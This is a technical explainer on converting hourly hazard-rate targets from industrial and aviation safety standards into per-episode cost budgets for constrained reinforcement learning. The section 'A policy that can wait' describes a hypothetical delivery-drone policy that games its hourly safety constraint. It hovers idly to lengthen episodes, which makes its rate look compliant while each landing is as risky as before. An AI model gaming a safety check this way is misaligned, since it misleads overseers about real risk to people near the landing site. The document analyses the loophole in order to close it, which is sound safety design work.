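# Converting Hourly Hazard Rates into Per-Episode Cost Budgets in Reinforcement Learning

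## From a failure rate per hour to a budget per episode

Engineers who certify machinery, railway signals and aircraft usually state a safety target as a maximum number of dangerous events per hour of operation. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to control something by trial and error, researchers instead assign a cost whenever the program behaves unsafely, add up the costs over one attempt at the task, and set a limit on the total. Anyone who wants a trained controller to meet an industrial target has to convert the hourly rate into such a limit. The arithmetic is short, but it depends on what the cost counts and on whether dangerous events occur at a steady rate.

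### What an hourly target counts

The hazard rate, written λ, is the expected number of dangerous events per hour of exposure. At 10⁻⁶ per hour, a machine running continuously would average one event about every 114 years. A fleet of a thousand machines would average one about every six weeks.

The best-known hourly targets come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. It assigns one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) to each safety function, an automatic action such as cutting the power to a robot arm when somebody opens the gate. If a function is needed less than about once a year, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. Functions in frequent or continuous use have a limit per hour instead, abbreviated PFH. SIL 1 covers 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each further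 level is ten times stricter, down to 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4.

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that the lower edge of the SIL 4 band limits what a manufacturer may claim. A system may fail less often than 10⁻⁹ times per hour, but the manufacturer cannot claim a lower rate under the standard. The bands come from the 2010 edition, which is still in force. IEC (2026) lists a third edition whose vote closed on 13 November 2026, and the draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps a table of hourly targets for continuous use.

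PFH once stood for "probability of dangerous failure per hour", but the standards have since changed the meaning and kept the abbreviation. The current meaning is the title of IEC's *average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour* (2025), a dictionary entry taken from the machinery standard IEC 62061. IADC Lexicon's *Probability of Failure Per Hour PFH*, a drilling-industry glossary, quotes a 2013 ISO report that calls the old meaning obsolete. The new name fits the quantity better because a probability has no unit and cannot exceed 1, whereas a machine can fail three times an hour. Doubling the time also doubles the expected number of failures, but not the probability of failure.

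Frequencies also add along a chain of components, as Rausand and Lundteigen show in their lecture slides, *Calculation of PFH*. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reproduces figures from a Siemens emergency-stop example: 9.06×10⁻¹⁰ per hour for the part that detects the pressed button and 5.00×10⁻⁹ per hour for the controller that evaluates the signal. Together these two components contribute about 5.9×10⁻⁹ per hour, not counting the contactors that cut the power.

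A PFH differs somewhat from an accident rate, because an emergency stop that breaks when nobody needs it does not cause an accident right away. When losing a function is immediately dangerous, PFH can be used as λ, and railway engineers call it the hazard rate.

### What an episode budget can limit

A reinforcement-learning task runs in episodes. Each episode starts from a reset and lasts for a duration T, ending when the task finishes or a time limit runs out. During the episode, the controller, or policy, reads the current state and picks an action once every control step, Δt. At 20 decisions a second, Δt is 0.05 seconds. Each step can bring a reward for progress and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. The cost is often 1 when the system is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise.

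The standard way to combine the two is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build it from an ordinary decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, an episode length of H steps, a reward, a discount factor, and a distribution of starting states. The CMDP adds a safety constraint, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy it. In the most common version the constraint is a budget d on expected total cost:

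E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ d

Here c₀ is the cost at the first step, c₁ the cost at the next, and so on. Wachi and colleagues also multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is just below 1, so that later steps count for less. An hourly target weights every minute of an episode equally, so it matches the plain sum, with γ equal to 1.

The meaning of the budget d depends on how the cost is defined. If every control step in an unsafe condition has a cost of 1, d limits the expected number of steps spent in that condition. If the cost of 1 applies only on entering the unsafe condition, however long the policy stays there, d limits the expected number of violation events. A designer may also want to limit the probability that an episode contains at least one violation event, which control engineers call a joint chance constraint. This constraint is harder to optimise because the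 probability is not written as a sum over steps. Assigning a cost only to the first violation allows it to be written as an expected sum of step costs, but the state must then include a flag recording whether a violation has already happened.

Suppose a robot completes 999 of 1,000 episodes without a violation, but in the remaining one enters a forbidden zone three times and spends a total of 60 steps there. This gives an average of 0.06 costly steps and 0.003 violation events per episode, and a violation probability of 0.001 per episode. The probability never exceeds the expected number of events, which never exceeds the expected number of costly steps, provided no event is so brief that it starts and ends between two steps. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality between the probability and the costly steps, and report that control theorists use it to replace the chance constraint with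 a conservative constraint on the expected total number of costly steps.

An hourly target is a count of events, so it converts most directly into a budget on violation events, d = λT. This conversion needs no assumption about how the events fall in time, because expected counts add up whether or not the events are independent. Converting the target to a violation probability requires assuming a steady, memoryless rate, and converting it to a number of costly steps requires knowing how long a typical violation lasts.

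### The exponential formula

To get the probability, cut the episode into n short intervals of length T/n. Assume that a violation is equally likely in each, whatever happened before. The chance of a violation in one interval is then close to λT/n, so the chance of getting through it safely is 1 − λT/n. A safe episode is one that gets through every interval, and the chances multiply:

(1 − λT/n)ⁿ → exp(−λT) as n grows

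The violation probability p is whatever remains:

p = 1 − exp(−λT)

If the rate changes during the episode, each interval has its own survival factor, 1 − λ(t)·T/n. For short intervals this is nearly exp(−λ(t)·T/n). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and with ever shorter intervals the sum becomes an integral from 0 to T:

p = 1 − exp(−∫λ(t)dt)

The probability p depends only on the area under the hazard-rate curve. Ten minutes of mild danger and one minute at ten times the rate give the same p, and when danger exists in only part of an episode, such as the landing phase of a flight, the integral covers only that part. A single hourly figure can mislead when the rate changes with age. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate the average rate for a part that wears, using the Weibull distribution common in reliability work. If such a part's failure rate rises in proportion to its age, running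 it from new for twice as long quadruples the integral, so a figure in failures per hour means little without the number of hours it covers.

With a constant rate the formula also runs backwards. A permitted probability p over an episode of length T corresponds to

λ = −ln(1 − p)/T

A policy that violates its safety condition in 1% of ten-minute episodes has a failure rate λ of 0.0603 per hour, since T is one sixth of an hour. That is about 6,000 times the loosest limit in IEC 61508, though a 1% violation rate might look respectable on a benchmark.

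The same reasoning gives the probability of a violation in a single control step, 1 − exp(−λΔt). This is consistent with the episode probability, because multiplying the survival probabilities of all T/Δt steps gives exp(−λT), the probability of surviving the whole episode.

Take a target of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a ten-minute episode and 20 decisions a second. The episode has 10 × 60 × 20 = 12,000 steps. The product λT is 10⁻⁶ × 1/6, which gives a violation probability of about 1.67×10⁻⁷ per episode, or one bad episode in six million. One step lasts 0.05/3,600 of an hour, or 1.39×10⁻⁵ hours, so the probability per step is about 1.39×10⁻¹¹. The same conversion applied to the upper limit of each IEC 61508 band gives:

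| Level | PFH band (per hour) | Upper limit per ten-minute episode | Upper limit per step at 20 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1.67×10⁻⁶ | 1.39×10⁻¹⁰ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1.67×10⁻⁷ | 1.39×10⁻¹¹ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1.67×10⁻⁸ | 1.39×10⁻¹² |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1.67×10⁻⁹ | 1.39×10⁻¹³ |

Numbers this small can cause rounding errors. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural-network software, exp(−1.39×10⁻¹¹) rounds to exactly 1, so a program that calculates the risk by subtracting it from 1 gets zero. Most numerical libraries include a function, usually named expm1, that avoids this problem.

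At these rates, λT is accurate enough without the exponential, since it agrees with 1 − exp(−λT) to about seven digits. The approximation fails when events are common. At 0.5 events per hour, a one-hour episode has an expected 0.5 violation events, but its violation probability is 1 − exp(−0.5) = 0.393. The two differ because some episodes contain more than one event. About 30.3% of episodes contain exactly one, 7.6% contain two and 1.4% contain three or more. Together these make up the 39.3% of episodes with a violation, and counting every event in them gives an average of 0.5 per episode across all episodes.

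Using λT as the violation probability overstates the risk, which is cautious in an estimate but makes a limit too loose. If the target rate is 0.5 per hour and the designer permits a violation probability of 0.5 in a one-hour episode, the inverse formula gives a permitted rate of 0.693 per hour, 39% over the target. Rates this high are far above the limits in IEC 61508, but they are ordinary for a policy early in training.

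The exponential also determines how much testing is needed to verify a target rate. A system with hazard rate λ runs for t hours without an event with probability exp(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt reaches 3.0 and to 1% at 4.6. These multipliers appear in the tables of Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence therefore takes 3 million failure-free hours, or 18 million ten-minute episodes. A million episodes without a violation would be weak evidence, because a policy exactly on target would achieve that 85% of the time, and a policy with twice the target rate would do so 72% of the time.

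### Whether a learned policy has a failure rate

All of this assumes that λ exists and is constant. That is a fair approximation for the hardware behind PFH, partly because engineers work to make it so. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating PFH, assumes constant failure rates throughout. For parts that wear out, it limits the permitted service life to the time by which 10% of specimens would have failed dangerously, before the rate climbs steeply. It also excludes systematic failures from the calculation, which are failures that come from a design mistake and recur whenever the same conditions do.

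IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the usual approach to software is to require more rigorous development methods at higher integrity levels instead of measuring a failure rate. Civil aviation takes a similar approach, and its guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software.

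A trained policy resembles software here. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, a neural network gives the same output every time it gets the same input. (Some policies deliberately randomize their actions, but that does not remove their blind spots.) If the policy steers a robot into a half-open glass door today, it will do so tomorrow when the door and the light are the same. A relay, by contrast, has a small chance of sticking on any given day. On this view, assigning the policy a hazard rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour treats its repeatable failures as if they were random like the relay's.

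Statisticians accept that a program may always fail on some inputs and never on others, but reply that nobody knows when the bad inputs will turn up. Ladkin and Littlewood define a function that equals 1 for inputs the program handles correctly and 0 for the rest, then apply it to inputs drawn at random from the conditions of use. If the draws are independent, the results form a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with a fixed chance of failure. When the trials are very frequent and each has a tiny chance of failing, this process approaches a Poisson process, in which failures occur in continuous time at a constant rate, regardless of when earlier ones occurred. The time to the first failure then follows the exponential formula.

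Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies the same idea to a learned component on an aircraft. The component's failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. In the glass-door example, if the robot meets a half-open door twice an hour on average, and one in two million of those doors is the kind it steers into, the hazard rate λ is 2 × 5×10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. All the randomness comes from the building, so the same policy with the same weights would have a different λ in an office full of glass.

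So the reply works, but the rate describes a policy in a particular environment, and evidence for the rate applies only as far as that environment stays the same. Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to follow the same distribution as past ones, and a similar distribution is not enough. Few policies trained in simulation could meet that standard on a factory floor.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think the assumption of a constant hourly failure rate is too strong for most real software. One of their example programs has a 16-bit counter that wraps round to zero, so it runs correctly 65,535 times and always fails on the next run. Another mishandles leap days. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next morning. They also point out that we learn little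 about how one copy would run for a million hours by running a million copies for an hour each, although both count as a million hours in the statistics.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that these examples violate the model's assumptions and so cannot refute it. A trial needs a defined starting state, and its outcome must not depend on earlier trials. The counter breaks both conditions. The leap day is an input nobody had observed, and no sound statistical method would have supported any guarantee about it. Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but Daniels and Tudor's list is still useful because a learned controller can encounter nearly every problem on it.

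Simulated training fits Ladkin's conditions fairly well. Every episode begins with a reset, and Ladkin and Littlewood allow the whole sequence of inputs between two resets to count as one input, so an episode can be one trial with failure probability p. A deployed robot has no such reset. Its motors heat up, its map drifts, and a policy with internal memory carries it from one job to the next. A policy that keeps learning fits the conditions even less well, because each update produces a new controller with a new λ, and the evidence gathered on the old one no longer applies directly.

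Bad situations can also persist. The aircraft component in Pai's example looks for no-entry signs during taxiing and confirms a sign when it detects one in at least 6 of 12 successive images. If it missed the sign in 10% of images and the misses were independent, it would fail to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000. But successive images of a sign in fog are nearly identical, and in the extreme case, where all 12 succeed or fail together, it would miss one sign in ten. Pai accepts that the images are correlated and uses the independent model only to set the requirement, not to check whether the component meets it. Pai also allows that the miss rate may drift if conditions change over the years.

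An arrival rate measured beforehand also doesn't account for people who trigger failures deliberately. Ladkin and Littlewood mention software with a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its critical job, and note that an insider who knew the trigger could set it off almost continually. Similarly, someone who discovers which doors the robot cannot see can arrange for it to encounter one.

Clustering, unlike drift or sabotage, invalidates only part of the conversion. Suppose violations still average 0.5 per hour but come in bursts of four that arrive at random. The expected number of events in a one-hour episode is still 0.5, so a budget of d = λT on violation events remains correct. The probability of at least one violation, however, drops from 0.393 to 1 − exp(−0.125), or about 0.118. A designer who did not know about the bursts and limited this probability to 0.393 would permit four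 times the intended number of violations.

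## Aircraft: risk concentrated in one phase of a flight

Like a training episode, an airline flight has a beginning, an end and a predictable average length, and some of its dangers exist only during takeoff or landing. Regulators state their limits per flight hour, but an engineer who analyses a landing system gets a probability per flight. To compare the two, the engineer has to divide that probability by a number of hours, which reverses the conversion d = λT. American guidance now contains two divisors, the average length of a flight and one hour, and the choice between them can decide whether an aircraft meets the limit.

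### How a flight becomes an hourly figure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the systems of large passenger aircraft through section 25.1309 of the US aviation rules, which covers failure conditions. A failure condition is the state that one or more failures produce in an aircraft, such as a loss of all braking on landing. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) gives stricter probability limits for more severe conditions. A catastrophic condition, which would kill at least two people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition and 10⁻⁵ for a major one. Because the limits are only "on the order of" these values, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit for catastrophic and hazardous conditions. The FAA also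 requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable the failure is.

The limits are based on accident records. The older European guidance in *AMJ25.1309 Change15* starts from about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of such accidents. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for all systems together is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The limit for one catastrophic condition is a hundredth of that, so a hundred such conditions, each at its limit, would reach the total.

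The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times the condition will occur over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Nobody can count either number before the aircraft enter service, so the circular gives a four-step calculation that treats an aircraft's life as a series of average flights.

The manufacturer first estimates the average flight duration T by dividing the expected total flight hours by the expected number of flights. It then splits the flight into takeoff, climb, cruise, descent, approach and landing, adding taxi time where it matters.

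The second step gives the probability of the failure condition on one such flight. Each component may have a different failure rate in each phase, including zero, and the varying-rate formula from the previous section combines these rates. *Normalized Average Probability*, on the mathematics website MathPages, compares two systems on an aircraft that averages ten hours per flight. One has a hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour throughout, while the other has a rate of 2×10⁻⁸ per hour for the first 30 minutes and zero afterwards. Both have a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight, because 10 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.5 × 2×10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁸.

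The third step averages this probability over many flights, which matters when a failure can stay hidden from one flight to the next. If the crew checks the component before every departure, all flights carry the same risk and averaging has no effect. The last step divides the average by T. For both systems in the example, the result is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is the limit for a catastrophic condition.

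An average flight can misrepresent the risk. Suppose a slow fluid leak becomes dangerous only after eight hours, on an aircraft whose flights average five hours. The average flight then has no risk from the leak, although some longer flights do. The FAA asks for a better model in such cases. For aircraft that fly routes far from any diversion airport, the manufacturer has to use the longest flight with the longest diversion.

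### One hour or the average flight

Paragraph 7.6.1.4 of the circular makes an exception to the last step. If a failure condition matters only in certain phases, the manufacturer has to meet the limit in those phases, and the risk can't be "averaged out over a flight of mean duration". The limit then applies to the probability per flight. To express that probability in the usual unit, the manufacturer divides it by one hour, whatever the actual length of the flight.

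Take a failure that can happen only during landing, with a probability of 5×10⁻⁹ per flight:

| Average flight | Divided by average duration | Divided by one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 5×10⁻¹⁰ per hour | 5×10⁻⁹ per hour |
| 1 hour | 5×10⁻⁹ per hour | 5×10⁻⁹ per hour |
| 30 minutes | 1×10⁻⁸ per hour | 5×10⁻⁹ per hour |

On the ten-hour aircraft, dividing the failure probability by the average flight duration gives half the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹, so the design passes. Dividing by one hour gives five times the limit, which exceeds the usual tolerance of a factor of three, so the same design fails. On the half-hour aircraft, the one-hour rule gives the lower figure, though both figures are too high. A landing failure with a probability of 8×10⁻¹⁰ on that aircraft would meet the limit under the one-hour rule, but dividing by the average duration would give 1.6×10⁻⁹, which exceeds it.

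The one-hour rule treats every aircraft as if it landed once an hour, so it allows a probability of 10⁻⁹ per landing on any aircraft. Dividing by the average flight duration instead allows 10⁻⁸ per landing on the ten-hour aircraft and 5×10⁻¹⁰ on the half-hour one.

*Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, a MathPages article by a contributor to the latest edition of the industry's safety assessment handbook, calls the exception a misunderstanding of why anyone divides by flight length. It argues that the division exists to put short-haul and long-haul aircraft under one limit, and that the limit should control deaths per passenger-mile.

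The derivation is in MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*. Suppose an aircraft carries k passengers at V miles per hour on flights of T hours, and has c expected catastrophes per flight. It then has kc/T expected deaths per hour and covers kV passenger-miles per hour. Dividing one by the other gives

deaths per passenger-mile = c/(VT)

The number of passengers cancels. Large airliners all cruise at about the same speed, so V is nearly constant and c/T ranks them correctly. This ratio is the probability per flight divided by the average duration, regardless of when in the flight the danger occurs.

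If MathPages puts the two systems from the earlier example on an aircraft with shorter, two-hour flights, the system with the constant rate stays at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The system that is dangerous only after takeoff rises to 5×10⁻⁹, because the aircraft takes off five times as often in the same number of hours. Dividing by the average flight duration already produces a higher hourly rate when takeoffs are more frequent, so a separate rule for takeoff risks would be unnecessary.

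By this measure the critic is right. A passenger who spends ten hours in the air bears the same total landing risk, 10⁻⁸, on one long flight at the limit of 10⁻⁸ as on twenty half-hour flights at 5×10⁻¹⁰ each. Under the one-hour rule, the long flight would have a landing risk of 10⁻⁹ and the twenty short ones a combined 2×10⁻⁸, so the short-haul passenger would bear twenty times the risk over the same distance. The exception also departs from the circular's definition of the average, which divides by the total number of hours flown.

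MathPages also argues that only the area under the hazard-rate curve matters. This argument is weaker, because the FAA uses the same probability per flight in both calculations, and the disagreement is only about what to divide it by.

There are still two arguments for a limit per landing. First, an hourly limit allows the landing system to be ten times worse on a ten-hour flight than on a one-hour flight, although the extra nine hours of cruising do not make the landing safer. Second, the hourly figure depends on a forecast of the average flight duration. If an airline buys the ten-hour aircraft from the table and flies it on two-hour routes, its landing figure rises from 5×10⁻¹⁰ to 2.5×10⁻⁹ per hour with no change to the aircraft. Compliance with a limit per landing would not depend on flight duration. However, neither argument explains why the limit should be the value that fits a one-hour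 flight.

Versions of the circular have differed on this exception. According to MathPages, the 1982 and 1988 editions each had one unclear sentence to this effect. In 2002 an expert group deleted the sentence from a draft known as "Arsenal". The FAA never formally adopted that draft, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did, and the critic says EASA still divides by the average duration in every case. If so, the landing system on the ten-hour aircraft could pass in Europe and fail in the United States.

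The one-hour wording returned in a draft that the FAA published for comment in December 2022. MathPages reports that several people objected and that the FAA never addressed the substance of their objections. When it issued the final rule, the FAA (2024) replied at length to comments on section 25.1309, mostly about hidden failures and matching the European text, but those replies do not mention the one-hour conversion. Industry associations asked the agency to publish a file with its responses to every comment, and it declined, saying that the rule already discussed the comments in detail.

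The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) has one table of probability levels, which each aircraft programme can apply either per flying hour or per sortie (one flight). For example, a mishap is "improbable" if its probability is below 10⁻⁶ in whichever unit the programme uses. Every crewed aircraft in the force averages more than an hour per sortie, so the per-sortie limit is stricter for these aircraft, by a factor equal to the average sortie length in hours. The Air Force encourages crewed programmes to use the per-sortie limit because the aircraft and the people in them are valuable, but it accepts hourly figures for drones that stay up for many hours. Unlike the FAA, it does not reserve the stricter unit for failures tied to one phase of flight, and it openly treats the difference between the two limits as a safety margin.

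The Air Force evaluates emergency equipment, such as an ejection seat, both per use and per flying hour (or sortie), and counts the worse result. Suppose a seat fails in one ejection out of 1,000 and pilots eject once in 100,000 hours. The hourly risk is 10⁻⁸, far inside the "improbable" level, because almost no flying hours involve an ejection. But a pilot who ejects faces a risk of 10⁻³, which the same table classes as "frequent". The Air Force allows special thresholds for equipment whose design requirements do not fit the table.

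### Faults that stay hidden

Including safe time in an average over many flights can also hide risk. Some failures, which engineers call latent, produce no warning. For example, a backup pump may break, and the aircraft will fly normally without a backup until a mechanic tests the pump.

MathPages describes a latent fault that leaves an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe and arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If each fault lasts 10 flights, the fleet makes 70 flights in that condition. If mechanics inspect so rarely that each fault lasts 10,000 flights, the fleet makes 70,000. Faults arise at the same hourly rate in both cases, but the second exposes a thousand times as many flights to the danger.

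The expected number of accidents from this exposure depends on the rate of the remaining failure needed to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the main pump fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and each flight lasts two hours. Seventy flights without a backup total 140 hours, so the expected number of accidents is 140 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.00014. For 70,000 such flights, it is 0.14.

The older four-step calculation captures the difference because its third step uses the probability that the fault is present on each flight, whenever it first arose. Let the fault arise at a rate of r per hour, and let mechanics check for it every m flights. By the end of the jth flight after a check, the fault is present with a probability of about r·j·T. MathPages averages this over all m flights and divides by T, which gives

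average probability per flight hour ≈ r(m + 1)/2

With r at 10⁻⁷ per hour, checks every 10 flights give 5.5×10⁻⁷, and checks every 10,000 flights give about 5×10⁻⁴. If the fault alone is classed as a major failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁵, the first schedule passes easily and the second exceeds the limit by a factor of 50. Both schedules would pass if only r were compared with the limit.

The 2024 circular is unclear about which quantity to calculate. Under its text, the manufacturer still adds up the probabilities for all the flights and divides by their number. But the formula below it, for a fault that nobody checks for before each flight, divides the probability for one unspecified flight by the number of flights. If the reader picks the last flight before a check, the probability is about r·m·T. Dividing by m and then by T leaves r, so the result does not depend on the inspection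 schedule. MathPages suspects that the FAA meant to replace the probability that the fault is present with a rate, and calls the published version impossible to carry out.

The definition of the average has the same ambiguity, since it counts the times a condition is predicted to "occur". In everyday English, the seven faults occur seven times, however long they last. MathPages replies that a condition, unlike an event, occurs wherever it is present. The wording made little difference while engineers applied these calculations mainly to catastrophic and hazardous conditions. Such conditions rarely go unnoticed, so each is usually present only on the flight where it begins. The problem arose when regulators extended the numbers to conditions that can be latent from beginning to end.

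The critic's reading is better for a fault whose only effect is to remove protection, because the harm then depends on how long the protection is missing. Other FAA rules are consistent with this reading. For a catastrophe that needs only two failures, one of which may be latent, the FAA limits the combined probability of the latent failures to 1/1000. For a single latent fault, this probability is roughly the fault's rate multiplied by the time between checks. The FAA had proposed the same limit for every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even where three or more other failures had to coincide, and the agency moved the broader limit into the circular as one acceptable method.

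The FAA also requires that, once the latent failure is present, the remaining probability of catastrophe be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. Without such a limit, an average of 10⁻⁹ could come from one flight in 100,000 with a risk of 10⁻⁴ per hour and 99,999 with no risk. The overall limit still applies alongside these two, because a design exactly at both would have a probability of 1/1000 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

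A designer who defines a cost for a learned controller faces the same choice between counting violation events and counting costly steps. Counting events works for collisions, but counting steps is better suited to the loss of a sensor that prevents them, because the robot may drive without it for anywhere from a second to a week.

### A policy that can wait

An airline's routes determine its average flight length, so the autopilot cannot reduce the hourly landing risk by circling for an hour. A learned policy may be able to extend its flights this way. Suppose a delivery drone takes six minutes per delivery, can violate its safety condition only while landing, and does so in 2 landings out of 100,000. Six minutes is 0.1 hours, so the drone averages 2×10⁻⁴ violation events per hour. To meet a target of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the policy has to change in a way that halves this rate.

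The agent could learn to land more carefully, or it could hover at a safe height for another six minutes and then land exactly as before. With the extra hovering, each delivery would take 0.2 hours, and the hourly rate would be 2×10⁻⁵ / 0.2 = 10⁻⁴, which meets the target.

The loophole is easy to see if N stands for the number of violation events in an episode and T for its duration, which now varies. The constraint on the ratio and an equivalent form without the division are:

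E[N]/E[T] ≤ λ

E[N] − λE[T] ≤ 0

In the second form, every safe hour adds λ violation events to the policy's allowance, which the policy can use later on a risky landing. Average-cost constraints, which limit the long-run cost per hour, have the same property.

Whether the drone would learn to exploit the loophole depends on the reward. If it receives a fixed reward per delivery, hovering halves its hourly reward, so it would do much better to land more carefully, even if that takes another 20 seconds. But if the reward has no penalty for time, hovering doesn't reduce it, and hovering is probably easier to learn than a good landing in gusty wind.

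Hovering does make people near the landing site safer, because the drone lands five times an hour instead of ten and they can expect half as many accidents. An hourly target makes sense for them. The benefit disappears if the operator buys a second drone to restore the old delivery rate. The two drones together then produce 2×10⁻⁴ violations per hour at the site, although each meets its own target of 10⁻⁴. The U.S. Air Force partly addresses this problem by requiring an estimate of total losses alongside the rate for its more serious risks. In its example, a hazard destroys an aircraft with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per flying hour. A 100-hour test programme then has about one chance in a thousand of a loss, while a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year can expect to lose one aircraft annually.

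Setting the budget in advance removes the incentive to hover longer before landing. With λ at 10⁻⁴ per hour and a planned duration of 0.1 hours, the drone's budget is 10⁻⁵ violation events per delivery. Its current landing uses twice that, however long it hovers first. The planned duration has to stay fixed, because if software recalculates the budget from each episode's actual length, hovering longer will increase the budget again.

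Counting only the time spent landing is less reliable. It excludes hovering at a safe height, but the policy can still add hours to the denominator by prolonging the safest part of the descent. A limit per landing avoids this problem because it does not depend on time. The designer can derive it by dividing the site's hourly target by the largest number of landings the site will handle in an hour, counting all drones. With a target of 10⁻⁴ per hour and ten landings, the limit is 10⁻⁵ per landing. The FAA's one-hour rule amounts to the same calculation but assumes one flight per hour for every aircraft, whereas here the number of landings per hour comes from the task.

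## Short training episodes for a long task

Unlike a six-minute delivery, a cleaning robot's eight-hour night shift is usually too long for one training episode. Designers often train on shorter episodes instead, stopping each one at a time limit even though the task would have continued. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain that truncating episodes this way can make training more efficient, because frequent resets expose the policy to more varied situations. Even when training uses shorter episodes, the safety target still applies to the whole shift.

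With a constant hazard rate, the budget λT is proportional to the episode's length, so a ten-minute episode gets 1/48 of the budget for an eight-hour shift. Giving every ten-minute episode the full eight-hour budget would permit 48 times the intended number of violations.

Violation probabilities do not simply add up. The chances of staying safe multiply, as they did for the intervals within one episode, so if each of n episodes has a violation probability p, the probability for the shift is

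1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A policy that violates its safety condition in 1% of ten-minute episodes has a 38% chance of at least one violation in an eight-hour shift, which is 48 episodes long, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁸ = 0.383.

### Danger that comes late

Suppose the robot's job lasts one hour. The hazard rate is zero for the first 50 minutes and 0.6 per hour for the last ten, when the robot cleans a loading dock among forklifts. Over the whole job, the expected number of violation events is 0.1, and the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%.

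A ten-minute training episode that begins at the reset covers only the first ten minutes of the job. Every episode is safe, so p is zero and the formula gives zero for any number of episodes, but none of them provides evidence about the dock. If the dock came first, the formula would overestimate the risk, because every episode would include the forklifts and combining six episodes would give 45%.

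Pardo and colleagues recommend randomising the starting states, because short episodes from a fixed start may never reach some parts of a task. If training episodes start equally often at each of the six ten-minute stretches, they average 0.1/6 violation events, and six of them add up to the correct 0.1. The probability of at least one violation in the full task is one minus the product of the six stretches' separate chances of staying safe, which gives 9.5%. Putting the average p into 1 − (1 − p)^6 gives 9.1%. This shortcut always understates the risk when the stretches differ in risk, and the error grows with the hazard rate. With a hazard rate of 6 per hour at the dock, it gives 49% when the true figure is 63%.

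The starting states also have to be realistic. After fifty minutes of work, the robot has a low battery, a full dirt tank and some error in its estimated position. A simulator that starts each episode with a fresh robot at the dock omits these conditions. The designer can save states from a few full-length runs and start episodes from those. The designer needs to replace these states during training, because the robot may reach the dock in a different condition as its policy changes.

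Short episodes work much better for a repetitive task. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop in episodes of only 200 steps, about a second and a half. It learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or two hours. Each hop is much like the last, so the first few seconds include nearly everything the robot encounters later.

### Episodes of different lengths

Episodes also vary in length when the task can finish early. If the hazard rate is 1 per hour and episodes last either 0.1 or 1.9 hours, equally often, the violation probability is 9.5% for the short ones and 85.0% for the long ones, an average of 47.3%. Using the mean length of one hour as T in the exponential formula gives 63.2%. This is higher because the formula's curve flattens as T grows, so lengthening an episode from 1 to 1.9 hours adds less probability than shortening it from 1 to 0.1 hours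 removes.

The same mistake also causes errors when converting episode data back to an hourly rate. A designer who observed violations in 47.3% of episodes and applied the inverse formula to the mean length would get 0.64 per hour, 36% below the true rate. Expected counts avoid this problem because their mean is exactly λ times the mean length. Here, the two kinds of episode average 0.1 and 1.9 violation events, which gives a mean of 1.

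For the same reason, the best estimate of the rate is the total number of events divided by the total number of hours. Calculating a rate for each episode and averaging those rates would count one violation in a 0.1-hour episode as ten per hour. With a constant hazard rate, both estimates are correct on average, but in this example the second has more than five times the variance of the first.

If the rate is not constant, the two methods also estimate different quantities. Suppose the short episodes take place on crowded floors at 5 violations per hour and the long ones on empty floors at 0.5. Dividing total violations by total hours gives about 0.73 per hour, the rate someone would find by counting violations over a year of such work. Averaging the two rates gives 2.75 per hour.

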